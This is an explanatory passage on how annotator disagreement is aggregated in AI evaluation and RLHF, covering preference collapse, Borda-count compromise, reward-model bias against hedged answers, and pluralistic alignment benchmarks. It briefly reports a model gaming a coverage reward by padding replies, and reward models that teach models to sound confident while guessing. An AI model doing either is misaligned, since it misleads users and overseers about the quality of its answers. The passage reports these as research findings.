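p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

In Jigsaw, a dataset of 1.8 million online comments, people who rated a nearly evenly divided comment twice contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives p = 0.176. If six of ten annotators call such a comment toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is

(0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65

The corrected split is about 65 to 35. The method then draws labels from the corrected shares and scores the model's answer against each label.

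Gordon and colleagues scored an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label. They used ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The classifier scored a perfect 1.0 against the majority labels normally used for scoring, but 0.73 against individual primary labels. A real model fell from 0.97 to 0.73, the same score as the imaginary classifier, so it had almost no room left to improve. On CIFAR-10H, where people mostly agree about what a picture shows, the imaginary classifier matched 91% of the labels.

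On the Jigsaw data, the classifier that always followed the majority caught only 49% of the individual judgements that a comment was toxic. The rest were about comments that most annotators found acceptable. Ordinary scoring doesn't count these as misses, because it treats the majority's label as the only one.

The correction can also erase dissent. When the minority's share is smaller than p, the formula sets it to zero and counts every dissenting vote as noise. Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 577 comments that some annotators had rated at least three times. It closed only 27% of the gap between measured accuracy and accuracy based on people's most frequent answers. The final score is an average, so in the example with 1,000 questions it would be 70% whether the same three people always dissented or everyone took turns.

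### Choosing whose view counts

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, argue that developers need to know who disagrees as well as how many. Their system lets a developer choose the people whose judgement the model should imitate. For a filter of toxic comments it works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment, from the text, the annotator's past ratings, and traits such as race, gender and politics.
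2. The developer fills twelve jury seats by trait, for example with six women and six men.
3. The system picks matching annotators at random, predicts their ratings and averages them.
4. It repeats this with 100 juries and reports the median verdict.

Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict individual annotators' ratings, using 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five annotators. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction per comment. The error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.87 to 0.60 for White annotators. When the model used only annotators' traits, its overall error was 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning how individuals differ from others in their group.

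Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries. In the dataset, the average comment's annotators were 74% White. The 16 juries the researchers analysed had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the average comment's annotator group, and they reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Annotators had disagreed more about the comments whose verdicts changed.

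A jury still gives only one verdict. If the same three in ten people dissent on all 1,000 questions and get seven of the twelve seats, a majority vote of the jury would always give their answer and leave out everyone else's. Jury learning makes the choice of whose answer prevails visible, but leaves it to whoever selects the jurors. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use the method to exclude a group, and recommend publishing the jury's make-up.

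In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) base the jury on the group a comment targets instead of letting the developer choose it. They argue that the people a comment may harm should have a special say in whether it is harmful, because they bear the consequences and probably know most about them. One part of their system identifies the group the comment targets. Another predicts how annotators from that group would rate it, using their demographic traits and their answers to a survey about online life.

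On the same data as jury learning, the error in predicting the targeted group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The weak point is identifying the group, because the system consults the wrong people when it names the wrong group. On 100 comments hand-labelled by the researchers, it named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. The results also measure how well the system predicts the group's ratings, not how often the majority had outvoted the group.

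Developers may not need to collect much personal information to predict how individuals will rate a post. A person's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem predicted their ratings about as well as a full set of demographic traits. Fleisig and colleagues warn that predicted opinions are no substitute for recruiting people from the groups concerned, and that members of a group may disagree with each other.

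### When overruling the minority is reasonable

Merging votes reduces errors. If each annotator independently gets a factual question right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. Keeping every dissenting vote on such a question would train the model on mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) therefore recommends working out how far a task depends on personal beliefs before deciding how to handle disagreement.

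On a question of values, the same arithmetic works against the minority. If 30% of people hold a view, it wins the majority vote of three random annotators 22% of the time, but the majority vote of nine only 10% of the time. Hiring more annotators makes the label more likely to match the majority view, but unless researchers keep the individual votes, it also makes the minority view less likely to appear in the data.

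Some decisions have to go against someone, even if the platform knows exactly what everyone believes. Gordon and colleagues made this point in 2021 about removing comments and about YouTube's decisions on whether a video can earn advertising money. A platform must either remove a post or leave it up, even if opinion is split 70 to 30. It can send disputed posts to a moderator if its model can recognise them, which the models trained on Arabic comments did poorly, but the moderator then faces the same choice.

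Siding with the majority overrules the fewest people on any one post. In the example with 1,000 questions, it overrules 3,000 of the 10,000 answers, the fewest any policy could. That is a reasonable defence if all ten annotators take turns in the minority, but a much weaker one if the same three people gave all 3,000 answers.

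## Does training on human preferences favour the majority answer or the hedged one?

Developers can't score most chatbot replies against a list of accepted answers, since a request for advice, for example, has too many good ones. Instead they ask people which of two replies is better and train the model on those choices. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is also consensus-weighted scoring, because a reply scores higher the more often people choose it. It can favour either the majority's answer or a compromise, depending on which replies people compare and how developers process the votes. Training can then make the model give the favoured answer almost every time.

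### From votes to rewards to replies

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, called the reference model.

1. The reference model writes two replies to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model, which gives each reply a single number, to predict the annotators' choices.
3. They train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

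Annotators often disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% in two 2022 studies that used trained annotators.

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If replies A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the share of people who prefer A is

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

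Developers fit the rewards with log loss, so the best fit reproduces the true share of annotators who prefer each reply. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the reply "no" to the flying question and 40% prefer "yes". In the best fit, the reward for "no" exceeds the reward for "yes" by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Anyone who knows this gap can work out that 40% of annotators preferred "yes".

The minority can disappear in the third step, in which the language model maximises

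average reward − β × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best response gives each reply a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β). For the flying question, this means that

odds of "no" = (odds of "no" in the reference model) × 1.5^(1/β)

With a neutral reference model, which gives each answer half the time, the results are:

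| β | Odds of "no" | "No" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% | 2% |

The model reproduces the vote only when β = 1. With a weaker penalty, it exaggerates the majority. At β = 0.1, a 51% majority becomes 60%, and a 62% majority becomes more than 99%. With no penalty, the model always says "no", as it would under proportion scoring. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences, "preference collapse".

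These figures assume that the reward model is accurate. Reward models often overfit their training data, and Xiao and colleagues point out that dividing the reward by β may then correct its scale. For example, if the learned gap is too small, a β below 1 brings the model closer to the true shares. A developer therefore can't tell from β alone how much of the minority's share the model will preserve.

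### When the reference model decides

Even with β = 1 and accurate rewards, the model matches the vote only if the reference model is equally likely to give either answer. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" 90% of the time. Its odds of "no" are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 1.5 gives 1 to 6, so the trained model says "no" only 14% of the time and usually gives the minority's answer. If the reference model never says "no", the trained model won't either, whatever the reward.

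Xiao and colleagues tested how unevenly reference models split probability between two replies. They generated pairs of replies with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities within each pair. The reference models usually gave one reply nearly all the probability, while the reward models split it much more evenly.

This imbalance is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems. A language model's probability for a reply is the product of its probabilities for each successive word or word piece, so longer replies usually have far lower probabilities. Xiao and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the imbalance. If so, two replies that express the same opinion at different lengths would also show an imbalance.

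### Preference matching

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied replies. If π(y) is the model's probability for reply y and r(y) is its reward, the model maximises the average of

r(y) − log π(y)

This average equals a constant minus the divergence between the model's probabilities and a target proportional to e^(r(y)), so it is highest when the two match. On the flying question, the best model answers "no" 60% of the time and "yes" 40% of the time, whatever probabilities the reference model gave. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other bonus or penalty produces this match, apart from added terms that don't change the best probabilities.

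Models trained with a bonus for spreading probability across responses sometimes wrote gibberish. One reply consisted almost entirely of the word "thank". OPT-1.3B had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is, where lower usually means more natural) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. This is probably because a language model can produce an enormous number of strings, nearly all of them meaningless, and the bonus encourages it to give them some probability.

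Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to replies that were reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. This reduced the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, without the gibberish. They acknowledge that their way of deciding which replies sound natural is somewhat arbitrary, and they didn't test large models. In the Llama setting with the 29% reduction, the replies also became less varied, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79. The comparison was with a reward model, so it doesn't show that the language model's preferences moved closer to people's.

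Matching preferences over whole replies can also favour a minority answer if it can be phrased in more ways. Suppose a model can phrase "yes" in two equally good ways and "no" in only one. If each "yes" has a weight of 1 and the "no" has a weight of 1.5, preference matching gives "yes" a probability of 2/3.5, or 57%, although most people prefer "no". To match opinions, developers would have to count replies with the same meaning as one answer.

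### How a compromise can win

With two replies, the one that most annotators prefer gets the higher reward. With more, a reply can win without being anyone's favourite.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied preference learning when annotators differ in ways the reward model has no data on, such as income or values. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen replies, the learned rewards rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others.

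Suppose someone asks a chatbot "Should the city ban cars from its centre?" and annotators compare four replies. The 60% of annotators who favour a ban rank the replies, from best to worst, "ban them", "ban them at weekends", "the council should decide" and "don't ban them". The other 40% use the same order but swap the first and last replies. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer the reply on the left to each of the others.

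| Reply | Over full ban | Over weekend ban | Over leaving it to the council | Over no ban | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Weekend ban | 40% | – | 100% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Leave it to the council | 40% | 0% | – | 60% | 0.33 |
| No ban | 40% | 40% | 40% | – | 0.40 |

The weekend ban wins, although nobody ranks it first and most people prefer a full ban. Everyone ranks the weekend ban above the evasive reply about the council, but opponents of a full ban rank the full ban below that reply. Without the evasive reply, the full ban would beat the weekend ban by 0.60 to 0.50.

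If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting reward for the weekend ban is 0.22 higher than for the full ban. With a neutral reference model and β = 1, the chatbot recommends the weekend ban 39% of the time, the full ban 31% and no ban 17%. With β = 0.1, the figures are about 90%, 10% and almost zero. So a preference for compromise and preference collapse can occur together, because the rewards make the weekend ban the most common answer and a weaker penalty makes the other answers rarer.

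Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability more than strong support, and repeat an old criticism that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise describes it as smoothing over sharp disagreement. Whether that is a fault depends on the question. A weekend ban may be a sensible policy for a divided city, but a chatbot that always proposes it hides that many people want something else.

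Annotators can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If supporters of a full ban pretended to prefer the evasive reply to the weekend ban, the weekend ban's Borda count would fall to 0.47 and the full ban would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives annotators an incentive to do this.

Near-copies of a reply can also change the result. Adding a second evasive reply, worded slightly differently, would raise the weekend ban's count to 0.75 and leave the full ban's at 0.60. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, but developers still have to decide which replies count as close.

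### Counting majorities first

The Borda result assumes that the reward model learns from the full vote shares. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce each comparison to a majority vote before training. Rewards then rank replies by how many comparisons they win. The full ban wins all three of its comparisons and the weekend ban wins only two, so the same annotators' votes produce a reward that favours the majority's first choice.

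This step also destroys the information that β = 1 would preserve. If "no" wins every comparison on the flying question in the reward model's training data, training can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the rewards past ln 1.5, so even a moderately strong penalty may not prevent collapse.

Some theorists argue that RLHF reflects majorities more closely than the Borda result suggests. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. In the cars example, by contrast, the reward model learns from everyone's preferences on every pair. How developers collect votes can therefore matter as much as the formula they fit to them.

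Real reward models also depart from both rules because they score all replies with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that some simplified reward models can rank one reply below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The proof doesn't show that such failures are common.

### How much average welfare can training lose?

Neither rule accounts for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often.

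Suppose 20% of users have low incomes. Mentioning the grant is worth 1 to each of them and 0 to everyone else, while leaving it out is worth 0 to them and 0.1 to everyone else. Mentioning it has the higher average value, 0.20 compared with 0.08, but 80% of users would vote to leave it out. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for failures to consider a minority's preferences when ethics requires it.

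In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how large such losses can get. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value that training achieves. In the grant example the ratio is 0.20/0.08 = 2.5.

They assume that people put a value between 0 and 1 on each reply and usually, but not always, choose the one they value more. A number η describes how reliably they do so. At η = 5, someone who values two replies at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that any method that gets one comparison per person has a distortion of at least

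(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

for some populations. At η = 5 this is about 2.5, so no such method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average.

For large η, the guarantee for RLHF without a penalty is at best about half as good. If the model must also stay close to a reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with η. Both results also apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues did not measure how much value deployed chatbots lose.

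An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, has the best possible guarantee for average welfare. It looks for a model whose replies people prefer to any rival model's at least half the time. If a third of people rank three replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Nash learning handles this cycle by giving each reply a third of the time. But when one reply beats all the others, as "no" does on the flying question, Nash learning without a penalty always gives that reply. An answer favoured by 40% of people can therefore disappear despite the guarantee.

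*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* also cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. That can't be true of every population. In the cars example, 60% of people share the same ranking, so hiring more annotators would never produce a cycle.

Developers could also collect more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues report that with only one comparison per person, developers can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between two passionate camps, since both may vote 50 to 50. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of preference in the population. Response times may also reveal how strongly people feel.

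Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained reward models to estimate a range of scores for each reply, with a wider range when annotators seem to disagree. In the training data, annotators had judged some pairs of replies on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The researchers then scored each reply by the low end of its range. With this method, the share of jailbreak prompts (requests designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers) for which the reward model scored the harmful reply higher fell from 25% to 13%. This caution is useful for dangerous requests, but on a contested question it would favour replies that nobody strongly dislikes and so push the model further towards compromise.

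### Do trained models give a narrower range of opinions?

OpinionQA, a set of survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early test comparing language models' answers with survey results. Xiao and colleagues cite its finding that the models often gave the dominant opinion more than 99% of the probability. This looks like preference collapse, but a model can also be overconfident for other reasons.

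*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined questions from 20 datasets, including OpinionQA and the multi-country survey collection GlobalOpinionQA, and asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means the model did no better than giving every option the same probability. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

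Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, improved forecasts on questions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people were divided. In their analysis, tuning helped the models follow the instructions, which improved the forecasts, but it also made the forecasts more concentrated, which reduced their accuracy. The models did worst at predicting the answers of religious and ideological groups.

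This is the clearest evidence that chatbot training narrows the range of opinions, but it doesn't isolate training on preferences, because instruction tuning also includes imitation of written examples. Hu and colleagues also read the raw models' probabilities for each option but asked the tuned models to state percentages. The overall effect was not always harmful. A 32-billion-parameter open OLMo 2 model trained with DPO scored 19.8, compared with 15.9 for the raw model. All 45 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

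*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a similar narrowing in creative tasks. Each of 25 models gave 50 replies to a request for a metaphor about time, and the paper describes these as forming two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the replies in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that they did not form two clusters. They also objected that the original study had used replies to unrelated prompts as its baseline for similarity, although any two replies to the same prompt will have something in common. Some excess similarity remained after they corrected for this, and changing the prompt made replies more varied. They leave open whether the general effect is real.

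*Artificial Hivemind* also examined reward models, using 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies. Scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges matched the average human rating less well when annotators disagreed. Part of this drop is probably due to sampling error. If annotators are evenly split between 1 and 5, the average of 25 ratings will typically differ from the true average by about 0.4, which makes it harder for any score to match.

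The study also found that reward models gave different scores to replies that people rated about equally. Such errors could make a language model collapse onto one reply even when no majority prefers it. If people like two replies equally but the reward model scores one of them 0.41 higher, a language model trained with β = 0.1 and a reference model that favours neither reply will choose the higher-scoring one 98% of the time.

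### Do people and reward models mark down uncertainty?

A model can also hedge by admitting that it isn't sure. The evidence indicates that reward models discourage this on factual questions. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions about mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. It compared direct answers with the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should rank a hedged correct answer above any wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one.

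All five models scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. So a language model trained on these rewards could learn to sound sure even when it is guessing.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. They averaged each model's internal activity separately for hedged and direct answers, took the difference, and removed that component before the model computed its score. Afterwards, the models tended to prefer direct answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on questions they couldn't.

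Annotators may be one source of the bias. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people marked down expressions of uncertainty in human preference data. But they didn't favour expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in the replies they rejected. The study's reward model also gave plain statements a higher average score (4.03) than emphatically certain ones (0.82).

Models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of uncertainty, while the versions without it did the opposite. Training could produce this pattern just by removing "I think" and "perhaps", without making "certainly" any more common.

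None of this shows how people or reward models rate balanced answers to questions of value. A reward model that penalises expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure whether the city should ban cars", might not penalise a direct statement about a disagreement, such as "Most residents want a ban, and a large minority strongly oppose it". The Borda result doesn't show this either, because annotators might accept a balanced answer or dismiss it as evasive, like the reply about the council. Researchers would have to collect ratings of such answers from people on both sides.

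*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own method for choosing annotators and combining their judgements. Developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each dimension in training.

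## What do pluralistic alignment proposals reward instead?

Preference training usually merges people's disagreements into a single score for each reply. Pluralistic alignment is the goal of building models that serve people with differing values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) divides it into three aims, which reward different behaviour and can conflict.

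### Three aims, one carbon question

An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a stated perspective, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

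In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked Americans whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions or let companies emit carbon to grow the economy. They sorted the respondents into three groups, with 49 people who supported strict rules, 8 who wanted no regulation, and 3 who wanted regulation balanced against its economic impact. The table applies each aim to this question and to the flying question.

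| Aim | Carbon question | Flying question |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | One reply that explains all three views | "Some people would and others wouldn't" |
| Steerable | The case against regulation, if the user asks for an opponent's view | "No", if the user asks for the view of someone afraid of flying |
| Distributional | Strict rules in 82% of replies, no regulation in 13%, a balance in 5% | "No" in 60% of replies, "yes" in 40% |

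The Overton reply to the flying question would score zero under VQA accuracy, as "it depends" would. It would also fail as a distributional answer, because no annotator gave it.

Ordinary chat training may already move models from the distributional aim towards the Overton one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes most of the loss of variety after such training to two changes. Trained models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful material, and they write longer replies that combine what several replies from the original model would have said. Replies can therefore become more alike while each one includes more views. This explanation works for open-ended questions, but not for multiple-choice surveys, where a model can't combine the options.

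### What the highest-scoring model would do

To score a reply for the Overton aim, researchers list the reasonable views and calculate

coverage = views on the list that the reply represents / all views on the list

A reply that argues only for strict carbon rules covers one of the three listed views and scores 0.33. Each additional listed view raises the score. There is no penalty for including views that aren't on the list, so the safest strategy is to include every possible view, whatever its merit.

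*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) recommends pairing coverage with validity, the share of views in a reply that people support. A reply with the three carbon views and three invented ones has a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.5. A bad argument with real supporters still counts as valid. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models also state how much support or certainty each view has, but note that the models of 2024 did this poorly.

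For steering, people or specially trained reward models rate how faithfully a reply reflects the requested perspective. If the raters reward whatever sounds typical of a group, a model does best by always giving the group's most recognisable opinion. This is mode scoring within the group, and it produces stereotypes.

Suppose 60% of a group favours strict carbon rules. Half of a model's replies favour them by default, and all of them do when a user asks it to answer as a member of the group. This steering moves the replies in the right direction but increases the error from 10 percentage points to 40. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking whether steering brings a model closer to the group's real answers. They also suggest including questions that different groups answer in nearly the same way, because stereotyped replies to these show differences that don't exist.

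The distributional aim has a different weakness. Under a strictly proper score, the best model reproduces the population's shares exactly, so each reply is a random draw from the population's answers. Two people who asked the carbon question would get different answers 31% of the time, and two who asked the flying question would get different answers 48% of the time. Neither person would learn that other answers existed. An opinion that 5% of people hold would appear in 5% of replies, even if it was harmful.

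Sorensen and colleagues suggest excluding unreasonable answers first. They see this aim as useful mainly for simulating populations, for example to try out a survey, and consider it unsuitable where developers need tight control, such as in customer support. Instead of giving users different answers at random, a chatbot could tell every user what share of people gave each answer ("about four in five respondents wanted strict rules").

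### Three kinds of benchmark

Sorensen and colleagues also propose three kinds of benchmark that keep competing goals or people separate for longer.

A multi-objective benchmark reports a separate score for each goal. One model ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose model A scores 80 for helpfulness and 60 for harmlessness, while model B scores 70 and 75. Neither outranks the other, so developers must decide which goal matters more for their purpose.

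A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can adjust to different priorities. It scores the model under several weightings of the goals, with instructions to follow each one, and adds up the results. If one weighting counts only helpfulness and another only harmlessness, model A earns 80 + 60 = 140 without adjusting. A model that could behave like A under the first weighting and like B under the second would earn 80 + 75 = 155. The benchmark assumes that values can be weighed on a common scale. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that many philosophers who believe in a plurality of values reject that assumption.

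A jury-pluralistic benchmark estimates how each member of a chosen group would rate a reply, then combines the ratings by an explicit rule. Jury learning takes a median verdict, but other rules are possible. For n positive ratings r₁ to r_n, Sorensen and colleagues give a family of rules:

welfare = [(r₁^(1−α) + … + r_n^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much the rule favours the least satisfied people. At α = 0, welfare is the ordinary average of the ratings. At α = 1, where the formula above is undefined, welfare is the geometric mean, the nth root of the ratings' product. As α grows without limit, welfare approaches the lowest rating.

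Suppose ten jurors rate two replies to the carbon question from 1 to 5. One reply argues for strict rules, and the eight jurors who support them give it 5 while the two who oppose them give it 1. The other reply explains all the views, and every juror gives it 4.

| Rule | Reply for strict rules | Reply with all the views |
|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 3.6 | 4.0 |
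| Lowest rating (α → ∞) | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The balanced reply wins under every rule except the average. With ratings like these, the one-sided reply has the higher average only if more than 75% of jurors agree with it, so on a question that splits people 60–40, the balanced reply would win under the average too. The lowest-rating rule protects minorities best, but it can let a single hostile juror decide the outcome. All the rules require good estimates of each juror's ratings, which may take a lot of data.

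### How much of the range do models cover?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built OvertonBench to measure coverage by asking people whether they felt represented. They recruited 1,208 participants who matched the American population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant wrote an opinion on three of 60 questions, rated how well replies from eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to sort people into viewpoint groups. A reply counted as covering a group's view if the group's members rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

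The models' coverage ranged from 0.351 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3, and only Gemma differed significantly from the average. Counting a view as covered when any of the eight models covered it would raise coverage to only 0.69. The ranking depended heavily on the topic. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the 15 political questions with 0.360, and DeepSeek V3 did worst with 0.220. On the other 45 questions, DeepSeek V3 came first with 0.492 and o4-mini came seventh with 0.396.

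Every view counts equally in this score, however few people hold it. About 60 people answered each question, and on the carbon question the ratings of three people determine a third of the score. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore calculate a second version that weights each view by the size of its group. On the carbon question, o4-mini satisfied only the 49 supporters of strict rules, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick satisfied only the three people who wanted a balance. Both models have an unweighted coverage of 0.33, but o4-mini's weighted score is 0.82 and Maverick's is 0.05.

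Weighting favors the majority again. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.524, higher than seven of the eight real models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that members of a large group often disagree about whether a reply represents them. Chance may also contribute, because averages from very small groups vary more and can more easily reach 4 when the typical rating is below 4.

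*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that coverage always improves as a reply includes more views, although one group's view may reduce another group's approval and long replies are harder to read. Coverage need not improve with each added view, because the score depends on people's ratings and a group may not feel represented by one line in a long list. But the score does not directly penalize length or annoying other readers.

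Repeating the survey for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the participants' ratings on the political questions. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but this overstates the predictions' accuracy because they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time, leaving the other seven scores in each ranking unchanged. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking and moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first.

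Automated judges may also have trouble telling views apart. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from arguments, found that language models overestimated the number of distinct viewpoints in a discussion. A judge with this fault could credit a reply twice for the same opinion.

### Training models to cover more views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models directly on coverage. Their scoring program compared each view in a reply with a list of reference views and allowed only one-to-one matches, so a vague statement couldn't earn credit for several. A reply could earn up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for keeping its views distinct and 0.2 for its format.

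In the study's main test, a score of 100 would mean that a reply clearly expressed every reference view. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 27.3 before training, when the prompt asked for several perspectives, and 47.2 after training, without that request. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the request. On an adjusted version of OvertonBench, however, Qwen's score rose from 0.337 to 0.428 after training, slightly below GPT-5.4's 0.441.

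The training therefore seems to have helped beyond its own data, but the lead over GPT-5.4 disappeared. One likely reason is that the training data and the main test came from the same collection of views, which a language model wrote and people reviewed. A model scores well on that test by covering this machine-written list, which may differ from the views people would give themselves.

In the same experiment, a model trained without the reward for distinct views kept writing longer replies after about 20 training steps, which Fu and colleagues describe as an attempt to inflate coverage. The extra length brought little benefit. On questions with five reference views, the main test score was 53.9 without the reward and 54.6 with it, and the share of distinct views was 91.4% and 97.7% respectively.

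A model that covers a wide range of opinions in a test may not do so in conversations where users state their own. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* introduces PLURALEVAL, which compares models' replies with claims from real online discussions. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), the method groups similar opinions and uses a model to judge which groups a reply expresses. Coverage fell systematically when the tested model was told the user's belief, so people who state an opinion may see fewer alternatives to it than people who ask a neutral question.

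### Covering both sides

AI companies also set goals for how their models handle contested questions. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it said the model should be able to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" and should not favour some views over others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that Meta cited left-leaning bias in language models as a reason.

Meta's goal resembles Overton pluralism, but many questions have more than two sides. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control. A reply that represented only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% who supported both regulation and gun rights would miss the other four. Its coverage would be 0.33, or 0.66 if each viewpoint were weighted by the share of people who held it.

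Meta also reported that Llama 4 gave replies with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. On OvertonBench, Llama 4 Maverick's coverage was 0.385, compared with 0.398 for Llama 3.3. The difference is too small to show that reducing the lean did harm, but there is no sign that it helped people feel represented.

A model can avoid taking sides by giving a vague reply that represents nobody. Among seven models, those that people had judged more neutral in an earlier study tended to cover fewer views, but with so few models, the correlation of −0.41 could easily be due to chance. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* adds that matching the distribution of public opinion isn't the same as neutrality either.

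### Can models follow a stated perspective?

The best evidence on steering comes from *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models could predict the next answer from a task description and some examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers. It compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned chat versions.

Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. For example, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy at predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. But its accuracy at predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, a task much closer to what chat training rewards, rose from 38.0% to 44.6%.

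The chat models could still use examples on ordinary tests with one right answer, where instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that chat training may give models strong priors that a few examples can't override, but they didn't test this explanation.

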